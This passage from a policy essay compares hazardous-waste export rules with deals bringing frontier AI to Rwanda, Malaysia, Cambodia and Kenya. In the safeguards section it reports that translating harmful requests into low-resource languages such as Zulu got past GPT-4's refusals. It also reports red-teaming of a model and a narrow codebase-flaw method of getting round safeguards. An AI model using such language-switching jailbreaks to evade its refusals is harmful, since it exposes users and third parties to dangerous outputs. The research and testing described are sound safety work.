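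The rule makes corruption harder, though it was not designed mainly for that purpose. Bribing one official in the importing country is no longer enough to open the trade, because the Commission must approve the country and an auditor must pass the plant. Compagnie Tommy in Abidjan could not have satisfied an auditor with a licence alone. The audit's weakness is that the exporter arranges it and wants the plant to pass. Requiring official accreditation reduces this risk, but a dishonest auditor could still approve a bad plant. A trader can also avoid the procedure by declaring waste as second-hand goods, so the regulation lets the Commission set criteria for telling the two apart.

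The rule does little to address the poverty objection. A government can apply because it is desperate for money, and the Commission does not ask whether that government had any alternative or whether its recyclers are getting a fair price. The workers' rights requirement gives some protection to workers, but not to a government in a weak bargaining position.

This omission matters less than it would have in Guinea-Bissau in 1988. Non-hazardous scrap usually does less harm than the waste in that contract, and the buyer pays for it because he wants the metal. An unlined pit in a swamp would fail the test, whatever the government's reasons for offering it. But the test can also work against poor states. A country that cannot afford wastewater treatment or reliable statistics may lose access to the scrap and some of the income that could have paid for them.

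## Agreements that bring frontier AI to lower-income states

Customs officers can hold a container of waste in port until an authority processes the paperwork. Frontier AI usually runs on the supplier's computers abroad and reaches people over the internet, so it can spread through a country without its government's agreement. In November 2025, OpenAI made a paid version of ChatGPT free for a year to users in India. No treaty requires a company to notify a government, let alone get its written consent, before offering a model to the country's citizens.

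India briefly tried a rule of this kind. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

Governments make decisions about frontier AI when they bring it into public services, host the computers it runs on, or promise a trading partner that they will keep their markets open to foreign suppliers. Rwanda brought it into public services through a 2026 deal with a company. In 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia made promises to the United States about market access.

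### Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic

On 17 February 2026 Rwanda, which the World Bank classes as a low-income country, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic describes it as its first such agreement with an African government to cover several sectors. Government developers get Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code, along with training and credits for building the models into other software. Anthropic will also support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths.

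The memorandum incorporates an education agreement from late 2025, which included 2,000 Claude Pro subscriptions for Rwandan educators, AI training for public servants, and a Claude-based learning assistant for eight African countries.

The two parties' announcements give no price. Claude Pro cost $20 a month in the United States when they made the education agreement, so 2,000 subscriptions would have cost about $480,000 a year. Neither announcement states whether Rwanda pays any of this, or what its agencies will pay once the credits run out. Neither mentions anything that Rwanda must give in return, such as data or a promise to use only Claude, but Anthropic gains teachers and government programmers who are used to its products.

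Rwanda and Anthropic both explain their deal by its public benefits. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said the country wanted AI that could work at national scale and fit local priorities. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly said the company was paying for training and support so that teachers, health workers and officials could use AI "safely and independently". Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation also stresses "strong country ownership" in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*.

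Officials told The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that the memorandum would strengthen safeguards for safety and data protection. The announcements do not describe any risk assessment prepared for Rwanda. Anthropic publishes a long report on its safety tests with each major model. Rwandan officials can read it, but they cannot learn from a general report how well the model will work in a particular clinic.

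Neither party mentions a parliamentary vote, a regulator's review or a public consultation. A regulator may still become involved, because Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to have authorisation before storing personal data abroad. This requirement could apply if a hospital sent patient records to Claude.

The memorandum will expire in February 2029 unless the parties renew it. Governments often use memoranda for commitments that are not legally binding, so Rwanda may be able to leave sooner, but the announcements give no terms for doing so. If ministries have built software around Claude by then, they will have to adapt it to another model and retest it.

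### The American export programme

Rwanda negotiated with one company, but the United States wants to offer governments whole systems from groups of companies, with diplomatic and financial support. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote these "full-stack" packages. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), a package includes hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care and farming.

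The US Commerce Department invited bids in April 2026 through the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). By July it had 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose the first 33 groups. American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The groups also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, so a poor government might be able to buy a package with an American loan.

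The department has named these sellers, but no lower-income government appears to have bought a package yet. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering every layer of the system. A smaller country might find such deals easier to afford.

Applicants must tell the International Trade Administration which markets they are targeting, how the business would work and how the sale would serve the American national interest. The July 2025 order does not require them to give the buying government safety test results for the models. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a way for buyers to evaluate the models themselves, in consultation with CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. It thought this would build trust in American systems. For governments worried about their sovereignty, it suggested placing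 the computers in the buyer's country and using hardware that hides the data from whoever operates them.

American officials can also change the terms of access later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from those countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Malaysian cloud company needs the new licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, but an American competitor that meets those requirements does not.

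In the same month, Qatar, a rich state, got access on a much larger scale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to the country.

### Trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia

President Trump signed separate trade agreements with the prime ministers of Malaysia and Cambodia in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia is an upper-middle-income country and Cambodia a lower-middle-income one. The agreements limit how the two governments may treat American digital companies, including those that sell AI, but neither agreement supplies any AI.

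The American Presidency Project and Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry both publish the text of Malaysia's agreement with the United States, whose preamble includes the aim of "increased alignment" on economic security. In the digital trade section, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services or make American companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. It also promised to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests. The wording seems to leave Malaysia free to require the same safety tests of every AI supplier, foreign or local.

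Cambodia made similar promises about digital services and taxes. It also removed its tariffs on all American goods, according to *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a summary by the American trade negotiators at USTR.

Both countries wanted tariff relief in return. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of 24% on Malaysian goods and 49% on Cambodian goods, and under the agreements each country faced 19%. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* reports that Malaysia also won exemptions for 1,711 categories of goods, worth about $5.2 billion a year, or 12% of its exports to the United States. Exempting those goods from a 19% tariff would save at most about $1 billion a year.

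The agreements set rules for whole markets, so they do not provide for telling either government about the risks of a particular AI model. Malaysians could read the text once their government had signed it, and many disliked it. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, they complained that the deal was rushed and one-sided, and that it let the United States withdraw if Malaysia made economic arrangements that Washington thought harmful to US interests. According to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, even the then trade minister admitted that the deal was lopsided, and Malaysia never ratified it.

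On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The White House replaced them with a temporary 10% duty under another law, so Malaysia no longer needed the agreement to avoid the original tariffs. In March Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". But neither government had given written notice of termination, as RANE points out, so the agreement's legal status was unclear. Cambodia said it would go ahead with ratification, according to Wester and Snedden of the Asia Society.

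### Kenya's health agreement in court

Malaysia's ministers backed away from an agreement after it lost its main benefit. Kenyan judges struck down another while their government still wanted the money. The Kenyan dispute was about health funding and health data, not frontier AI, but it tested whether a government can accept such terms without consulting its people.

Kenya and the United States signed a health cooperation framework in Washington on 4 December 2025, with a related data-sharing agreement. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years, according to Channel Africa's *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional*. Countries with such deals must also increase their own health spending (Creamer Media, 2025). Kenya promised an increase of about $850 million, which seems to explain why The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) gives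 the total as $2.5 billion.

The Consumers Federation of Kenya went to court within a week. It demanded that any decisions based on Kenyan health data be public, open to audit and supervised by both countries, with consumer representatives taking part. President William Ruto assured Kenyans that their data would be safe, and the American envoy, Carla Benini, later said patient data under the deal was anonymised.

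The High Court first suspended the transfer of sensitive health data and then, on 19 December, the whole framework. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* reports that the second order came in a case brought by Senator Okiya Omtatah. He argued, among other things, that the government could not make such binding commitments without Parliament.

The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the judges feared that patients with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria might die if their treatment stopped. The government had told them that the programmes served about 1.4 million people. The challengers replied that the government had already increased its health budget to cover possible shortfalls. The judges let the framework go ahead without deciding whether it was constitutional.

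On 8 December 2026, High Court judge Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements void. KELIN, a Kenyan group that campaigns on health and human rights, reports in *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) that the government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge accepted that the framework was not a treaty but held that the executive still could not bind Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation. She refused to suspend her ruling for 30 days, and the framework lapsed "with immediate effect", in the court's words, quoted in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

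The ruling concerns how the government makes binding agreements with other states, so the same reasoning could apply if Kenya bought an AI package through an agreement with the United States. It would less clearly apply to a memorandum with a private company, like the one Rwanda signed.

### Which states can test a model

A government that wants to check a supplier's claims needs people who can test the model. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of public bodies for this work. Kenya, the only lower-income country among them, had no dedicated institute at the time. In January 2025, India announced a national AI safety institute that draws on universities and other research centres. In October 2025, the leaders of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional organisation, agreed to set up an AI safety network that would include Malaysia and Cambodia.

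*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations advisory body, looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. Seven countries belonged to all the initiatives, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, belonged to none.

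The table uses the lists of signatories to place the states discussed above.

| State | World Bank income group, 2025 | In any of the seven initiatives? | Founding member of the testing network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Low | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | Yes | Yes |
| India | Lower-middle | Yes | No |
| Cambodia | Lower-middle | No | No |
| Malaysia | Upper-middle | No | No |

The figure of 118 is out of date as a measure of who takes part in talks. Cambodia signed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, after the count was made. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance open to all 193 UN members. The figure also never measured technical ability, because signing an agreement, as Rwanda did with the Bletchley Declaration, does not give a ministry engineers or computers.

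Researchers in Rwanda and Kenya have tested AI models for particular medical uses. Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. Experts rated answers to a sample of the questions and scored all five models above local clinicians. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, than in English, but still better than the clinicians.

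*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, a Nairobi company. Clinicians who used an assistant based on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study, so the study was not independent of the supplier.

Both studies give a health ministry better evidence than a sales presentation would. But they tested whether a model gives good medical answers, not whether it would help a criminal or take harmful actions when connected to government software. These countries have the local doctors and patients needed to test medical answers, but testing for those other risks requires AI safety specialists and often the supplier's cooperation.

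### Safeguards in Swahili and other languages

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may work less well in languages with little training text. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried several such languages in turn succeeded 79% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures don't show how large the gap is now.

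Singapore's AI safety institute led the international testing network's 2025 study of newer models, and Kenya took part. The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models that anyone can download. The prompts were in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay, Telugu and English, and covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that how well the safeguards held depended on both the language and the type of harm.

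The participants also compared human graders with an AI grader and found that the AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. This makes testing more expensive for a poor state. Automatic grading is the cheap way to mark thousands of answers, but a Kenyan tester would still need Swahili speakers to check the grades.

Singapore organised another exercise, in which people from nine Asian countries, including Malaysia, India and Indonesia, tried to get culturally biased answers from four models. According to the exercise's report, published in February 2025, about 69% of the successful attempts were in regional languages and 31% in English. These percentages depend partly on how many attempts the testers made in each language, so they are not failure rates.

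A model can also be less capable in a smaller language. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, on a general knowledge test, its Claude Opus 4.1 model scored about 90% as well in Swahili as in English and about 80% as well in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Newer models may do better. Kinyarwanda was not among the languages in Anthropic's table or in the network's test, so a Rwandan official could not look up either result for the language most of the country's patients and pupils speak.

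## Whether the doubts about consent apply to frontier AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the trade the Ban Amendment restricts with agreements like those Rwanda, Malaysia and Cambodia signed. One can raise the same three objections to both, but each relies on facts that held for waste and may not hold for AI.

### What it costs to refuse

The poverty objection would hold if a government was too poor to refuse an AI system it did not want. Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic does not look like such a case, because Rwanda would have been no worse off than before if it had refused. The 2,000 subscriptions, the only part of the deal that can be priced, are worth about $480,000 a year, or roughly 0.003% of Rwanda's national product of about $14 billion. The waste firms offered Guinea-Bissau a yearly sum close to its whole annual product. Rwanda could also have gone to another company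 or used a model that anyone can download.

Malaysia and Cambodia were under much more pressure. The United States made a threat by Nozick's test, because countries that refused its terms faced higher tariffs than they had paid before. If the exempted $5.2 billion of Malaysian goods was 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, those exports totaled about $43 billion. A 24% tariff on all of them would have cost $10.4 billion a year, compared with $7.2 billion for a 19% tariff on the goods without an exemption. Refusing could have added about $3 billion a year in duties if trade had stayed the same. American importers would have paid the duties, but they would have pressed Malaysian suppliers for lower prices.

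One reply is that no country has a right to sell to Americans at a low tariff. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling weakened this reply, because it meant that the president had made a threat that the emergency law gave him no power to carry out.

However, the two governments promised only to limit how they regulate American companies, not to install any particular system. Malaysia's minister declared those promises void once the tariffs had gone. The poverty objection is a reason to release the governments from the promises, but not to stop American companies from selling AI to Malaysians who want it.

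A donor could put a government under worse pressure by making money for medicines conditional on using AI. Kenya's appeal judges let the American health framework go ahead because they feared patients might die without it. If the framework's money had depended on using an American AI diagnostic system, Kenya's health ministry would have had no acceptable alternative, and its agreement would have been poor evidence that it wanted the system.

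### Dependence after signing

A government can also lose its freedom to refuse after it has signed. Suppose Rwandan ministries build software around Claude during the free period, and moving to a rival in 2029 would cost $600,000 in new code and testing. If the rival charges $200,000 a year for three years, Anthropic could charge up to $400,000 a year before switching would save Rwanda money. Rwanda would be no poorer than in 2026, but refusing Anthropic's terms would be much more expensive. The poverty objection may therefore be weak when a government first accepts a system and stronger when it renews.

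The supplier's government can also interrupt the service. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The government lifted it on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a Rwandan school using one would not have lost access.

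India complained in Washington, and *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, as saying American officials had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". This is only one side's account, and the assurance would be hard to enforce. *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that by late July the State Department had told American diplomats to rebut claims that Washington could switch off models overnight. Those claims were hard to rebut because governments had just seen two models go off overnight.

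Rich states depend on American models too. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes alarm among European and Canadian leaders. Countries differ here in their bargaining power, which does not always follow income. In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) points out that India has more AI users and developers than any country except the United States and China, and that no large AI company can ignore it. He thinks India should use this leverage rather than try to build its own frontier model, because it lacks the computing power and a chip industry. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that the Indian government has nevertheless begun planning AI infrastructure under domestic control.

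Rwanda has about 14 million people, and no AI company's plans depend on them. It can still protect itself by keeping more than one supplier, because a government that can switch suppliers loses less by refusing one of them. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI* that South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has refused to align the country with either Washington or Beijing on AI.

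### Whether anyone can assess a frontier model

The capacity objection can justify a ban aimed at poorer states only if their officials cannot assess or manage a system that officials in richer states can. That was roughly true of the *Probo Koala*'s waste, which Rotterdam could treat and Abidjan could not.

Some evidence suggests that governments in lower-income states struggle with AI. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) describes a scandal in South Africa, where officials drafted policy with an AI system that presented invented material as fact. Checking the draft would have prevented this, and that did not require a safety laboratory. Rich countries have had the same trouble. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government after a report it had prepared with AI was found to contain invented references.

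The American order of June 2026 is better evidence about assessment, because the supplier and its home government disagreed over a model that both had tested. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the model's safeguards before its release. According to the statement, none found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests.

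Anthropic understood that the government had then learned of a narrower method, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It added that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

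Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government may have had undisclosed evidence. But the two organisations best placed to judge the model still disagreed about whether one finding justified withdrawing it from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. At the end of 2026, official evaluators in rich countries were still warning that the most capable models were becoming harder to monitor.

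The case for singling out poor states is weaker for frontier AI than for hazardous waste. Germany can justify not exporting hazardous waste to Ghana on the ground that German plants can treat it safely, but nobody can yet claim that rich countries can handle frontier AI safely. If a Rwandan hospital's consent is worthless because the hospital cannot fully assess Claude, so is an American hospital's, since both rely on Anthropic for much of what they believe about the model. A person who takes the capacity objection seriously should therefore doubt everyone's consent and want rules that bind the supplier wherever it sells, because a ban on exports to poor states would not protect the American hospital.

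Poorer states are still at a disadvantage. American and British testers worked with Anthropic before the release, and the American government could order the company to stop, but Rwanda can do neither. The safeguards may also be weaker in Kinyarwanda, and fewer people outside Rwanda can check them. But these gaps can be as much a reason to include poorer states as to ban sales to them. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that African policymakers worry that their languages are missing from large models. If companies could not sell in Africa, they would have even less reason to train and test their models in African languages.

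Sharing test results is also easier for AI than for waste. Each load of battery scrap is different, so a good result in Hamburg is weak evidence about the next container to reach Tema. A company usually serves the same AI model to many countries, so a British test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack is useful to Rwanda too. Small states have begun to cooperate in other ways. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions an AI playbook that Singapore and Rwanda developed through the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. Rwanda would still need its own tests of the model's answers in Kinyarwanda and of any software its ministries connect to the model.

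### Who gains when a government signs

An official can take a bribe to approve an AI system as easily as to approve a load of waste. But free subscriptions offer less money to steal than a large data centre would, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone paid a bribe for the agreements with Rwanda, Malaysia or Cambodia. A minister may also sign for the publicity. He can announce a national AI programme this year, and will have moved to another job by the time patients get wrong advice or agencies face higher bills.

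The corruption objection is strongest where the government wants AI for use against its own people. Such a government understands what it is buying. It gains control, and the people it watches bear the harm. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises work by a researcher named Arun, who sorts harm from technology in poorer countries by who causes it. One example is China's sale of surveillance technology to states such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Another is Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database, which Arun attributes to a local elite because an Indian software billionaire helped to create it. Arun faults it for shutting people out of local welfare. Restraint by exporters would not have prevented that, since Indians built the system themselves.

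European lawmakers came close to copying the Basel ban for some AI systems. In June 2023, during negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament voted to add a ban on exporting AI systems intended for practices that the Act would prohibit inside the EU. The Parliament justified the ban by the "particularly harmful effect" of such systems on fundamental rights, which it considered just as unacceptable outside Europe (European Parliament, 2024). The passage contains no exception for a foreign government that wants the system.

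European firms were already exporting surveillance technology, so there was a trade to restrict. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) gives two examples: the French firm Idemia sold facial recognition to Shanghai's police, and the Dutch firm Noldus sold software that reads facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* adds that Israeli police used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem.

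The negotiators left the export ban out of the final deal. Amnesty International argues in *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* that this sets up a "dangerous double standard", because European firms may profit abroad from technology that the law treats as intolerable at home. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, confirms that companies may still export systems banned in Europe.

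The Parliament's proposal was better suited to the corruption objection than the Ban Amendment is. It covered systems based on what they do and applied to every country outside the EU, regardless of wealth, so it would have covered sales to China's police as well as Rwanda's. It rightly disregarded the buyer's consent, because the people under surveillance had not given theirs. This is close to Pogge's complaint about rulers who sell what belongs to their people.

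A ban based on intended use would cover few sales of frontier AI. A ministry can use the same model to answer citizens' letters and to sort letters its police have intercepted, so the supplier would have to limit what the ministry does with the model and watch for violations. The supplier can do this when it runs the model on its own computers, though it then holds a record of a foreign government's work. It can do much less once a government has downloaded the model.

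Moving the computers into the buyer's country makes it harder for a foreign supplier to cut off service, but it may make this problem worse. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites a warning by Jiang and Belli that governments may use the language of digital sovereignty to hide their ambition to control their people more. Patients in Rwanda have reason to fear that a foreign supplier could switch off a hospital's AI assistant, but dissidents in some other countries have reason to want a supplier that could switch off the one their police use.

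### Digital colonialism and ethics dumping

Critics of digital colonialism would say that it is not enough for one agreement to be fair. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) summarises two of them. Birhane argues that the motives behind algorithmic technology mirror those of historical colonialism, with corporations now leading. Munn thinks the labour behind AI can repeat the exploitation of colonial resource extraction. On this view, Anthropic's gift to Rwandan teachers could start a relationship in which Rwanda supplies users and data while the profits and decisions stay in California.

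This could turn out to be true, but a gift that creates customers is not enough to show it. Companies also give free trials to rich customers, and the announcements about Rwanda do not mention any transfer of data in return. The critics would need to show that Rwanda gets an unfair share of the gains, or that it can no longer leave the arrangement. If they showed the first, the obvious remedy would be better terms, as it was for Wertheimer's kind of exploitation, because cutting Rwanda off would leave it with no share.

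Ethics dumping is a more precise idea. According to *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), a unit of the European Commission introduced the term in 2013 for moving unethical research to countries whose laws do not prevent it. Some researchers do this deliberately, and others because they know or care too little about ethics. Drug trials were an early concern. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later listed ethics dumping among the risks of digital technology.

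*Decolonial AI* (2020) applies the term "ethics dumping" to Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, which tested its methods in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in richer countries. The firm chose those two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. The paper also describes "ethics shirking", which means doing no more to protect people from harm than local law requires.

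Rwanda's memorandum is not a case of the same behaviour, though the Guinea-Bissau contract clearly would have been. Anthropic sells Claude to Americans and Europeans, so it is not sending abroad a product it may not sell at home. The charge would fit a company that tested a diagnostic system on Rwandan patients because American law did not yet allow the company to use it on Americans.

Even then, someone could defend the company by arguing that a system too risky for American patients may be a good choice for Rwandan ones. An American who can't use the system will normally see a doctor, while a patient in a Rwandan village may see only a community health worker. This resembles the argument of the World Bank memo, but it is stronger here because the villager who runs the risk also gets the diagnosis. The defence fails if the company went to Rwanda mainly because injured patients there were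 unlikely to sue, or if nobody told the patients that they were part of a test.

### Governments that ask for access

The G-77 asked rich countries to stop sending hazardous waste, but developing countries have made no similar request about frontier AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that AI could be "a transformational driver" of prosperity and that every country should be free to build its own models. His Malaysian counterpart, Mohamad Haji Hasan, asked that developing countries become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He also objected to a future in which these countries supply the water, energy and land for data centres while the main profits go elsewhere.

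African governments are competing for the same investment. AI dominated the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026, as Ndege (2026) reports in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*. But African views of AI range from hope that the continent can skip stages of development to fear of a new economy of extraction, according to Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term Global South in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) warns that talk of a single "Global South" encourages the stereotype that everyone in it is technologically illiterate. Putting India and Rwanda in the same category of an annex would be a similar mistake.

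These requests weaken the case for a ban more than any other difference between waste and AI. If the United States forbade AI exports to Senegal for Senegal's own good, without a request like the one Senegal made about waste, that would be paternalism. India's reaction to the order of June 2026 suggests how governments would respond. The order served American security and applied to rich and poor countries alike, yet India sought a promise that it would not happen again.

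A sceptic can answer that ministers who want AI may speak for business or for themselves, like the trade officials in Senegal whom opponents of the waste ban tried to recruit. That could be true in any one country, but the sceptic would have to believe it of nearly every government that has spoken on the subject, including democracies whose voters use AI heavily. Yadav cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19% of Americans.

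### Differences between waste and AI

| | Hazardous waste | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Why the exporter sends it | To avoid the cost of dealing with it at home | To win customers for something it also sells at home |
| Who may benefit in the importing country | The treasury, or a recycler and its workers | Patients, pupils, firms and officials |
| Where harm mostly falls | Near the dump or smelter | On users and the people they affect, sometimes in other countries |
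| What can change after delivery | Little, though drums can leak | The model, its price and the terms for data |
| What happens when the deal ends | Buried waste stays where it is | A hosted service stops, and people who rely on it lose it |

The exporter's motive matters because it affects how much care the exporter takes. A company that sells the same model to American hospitals has a reason to fix the model's medical errors, and American doctors will report many of them. The waste firms lacked a similar reason to be careful, since nobody at those firms would have had to live beside the pit in Guinea-Bissau. American use of a model only partly protects patients abroad, because American doctors will not find errors that occur only in Kinyarwanda or only with diseases they rarely see. If the company offers a product only abroad, patients there do not have even this protection.

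AI changes after delivery, so a single consent to it covers less than a Basel consent to a regular waste shipment. Within four months of signing its three-year memorandum with Rwanda, Anthropic was offering Fable 5 on new terms that required the company to keep customers' data for 30 days. It wanted the data to detect and study jailbreaks, and admitted that the change had a downside for its relations with customers. A hospital that had agreed to send patient records to an earlier model under the old terms would have good reason to reconsider before upgrading. A consent rule for AI would need to require a new notice when the supplier changes the model or its data terms.

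On the other hand, a government can undo a bad decision about AI more easily than a bad decision about waste. If a minister is found to have taken a bribe to install a diagnostic system, his successor can switch it off but cannot recover leaked patient data or undo the harm from a wrong diagnosis. A flat ban is most useful when mistakes are permanent, so it is harder to justify for most uses of hosted AI.

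An importing state also cannot consent on behalf of other states that an AI system puts at risk, for example when criminals in one country use it to attack hospitals in another.

The two trades overlap in one respect, because the computers that run AI wear out and become waste. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that demand for newer hardware will add to the electronic waste reaching Africa, and cites an estimate of 15,000 tons for the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra. It counts only 11 African countries with a national law, policy or regulation on such waste. The Basel rules apply to servers that an exporter discards, whatever the importing government thinks of AI.

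### A free diagnostic assistant under three rules

In an invented example, a foreign company offers the health ministry of a low-income country a diagnostic assistant, free for three years. The country's clinics see a million patients a year and misdiagnose 100,000 of them. Three-quarters of the patients speak the country's main language, in which local doctors have already tested the assistant. For them, it cuts errors by 16%, the same reduction found in the study of Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. The other quarter speak a smaller language in which nobody has tested it. It may work equally well for them, or it may mislead clinicians and raise errors by 20%.

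The table gives the number of misdiagnoses that each rule would prevent over the three years, after subtracting any that the assistant causes. The numbers are based on the assumption that a test in the smaller language gives the right answer and that the ministry acts on it.

| Rule | If it works in both languages | If it does harm in the smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| Consent alone, with an immediate launch everywhere | 48,000 | 21,000 |
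| Export ban | 0 | 0 |
| Request plus proof of capacity, after 12 months | 32,000 | 24,000 |
| Request plus proof of capacity, after 19 months | 22,700 | 17,000 |
| Main language at once, smaller language after a 12-month test | 44,000 | 36,000 |

If consent alone is enough, the ministry can have the assistant in its clinics next week. The rule does little more than prevent the company from imposing the system on an unwilling government. In the bad case, the country still benefits overall, but speakers of the smaller language suffer 5,000 extra misdiagnoses a year, and they may well have less influence over the minister than the patients who gain. How weak the rule is depends on the minister. A careful one can test the system first, but one who wants a launch before an election will probably skip the test.

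A ban protects those patients, prevents dependence on the company, and removes any reason to bribe the minister. But under a ban, there would also be between 21,000 and 48,000 misdiagnoses that the assistant would have prevented. The ban may not keep AI out of the clinics either, because nurses can use public chatbots on their phones. The ministry would then have no test results for those chatbots and no agreement on what happens to patients' data. To prevent this, the exporting state would have to cut off the whole population's access to public chatbots.

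The third rule resembles the EU's for scrap metal. The ministry must ask for the assistant and show that it has tested the answers in both languages, that someone will track errors, and that the clinics can go on working if the service stops. This prevents the careless launch, but a very poor ministry may not be able to afford the tests. Delay can also harm patients, whereas a smelter that waits for a permit loses money. Compared with an immediate launch, a 12-month wait prevents 3,000 more errors in the bad case but 16,000 fewer in the good one. The governments that applied early to import European scrap waited almost 19 months for a draft answer. With a wait that long, the ministry would have done better to launch at once in either case.

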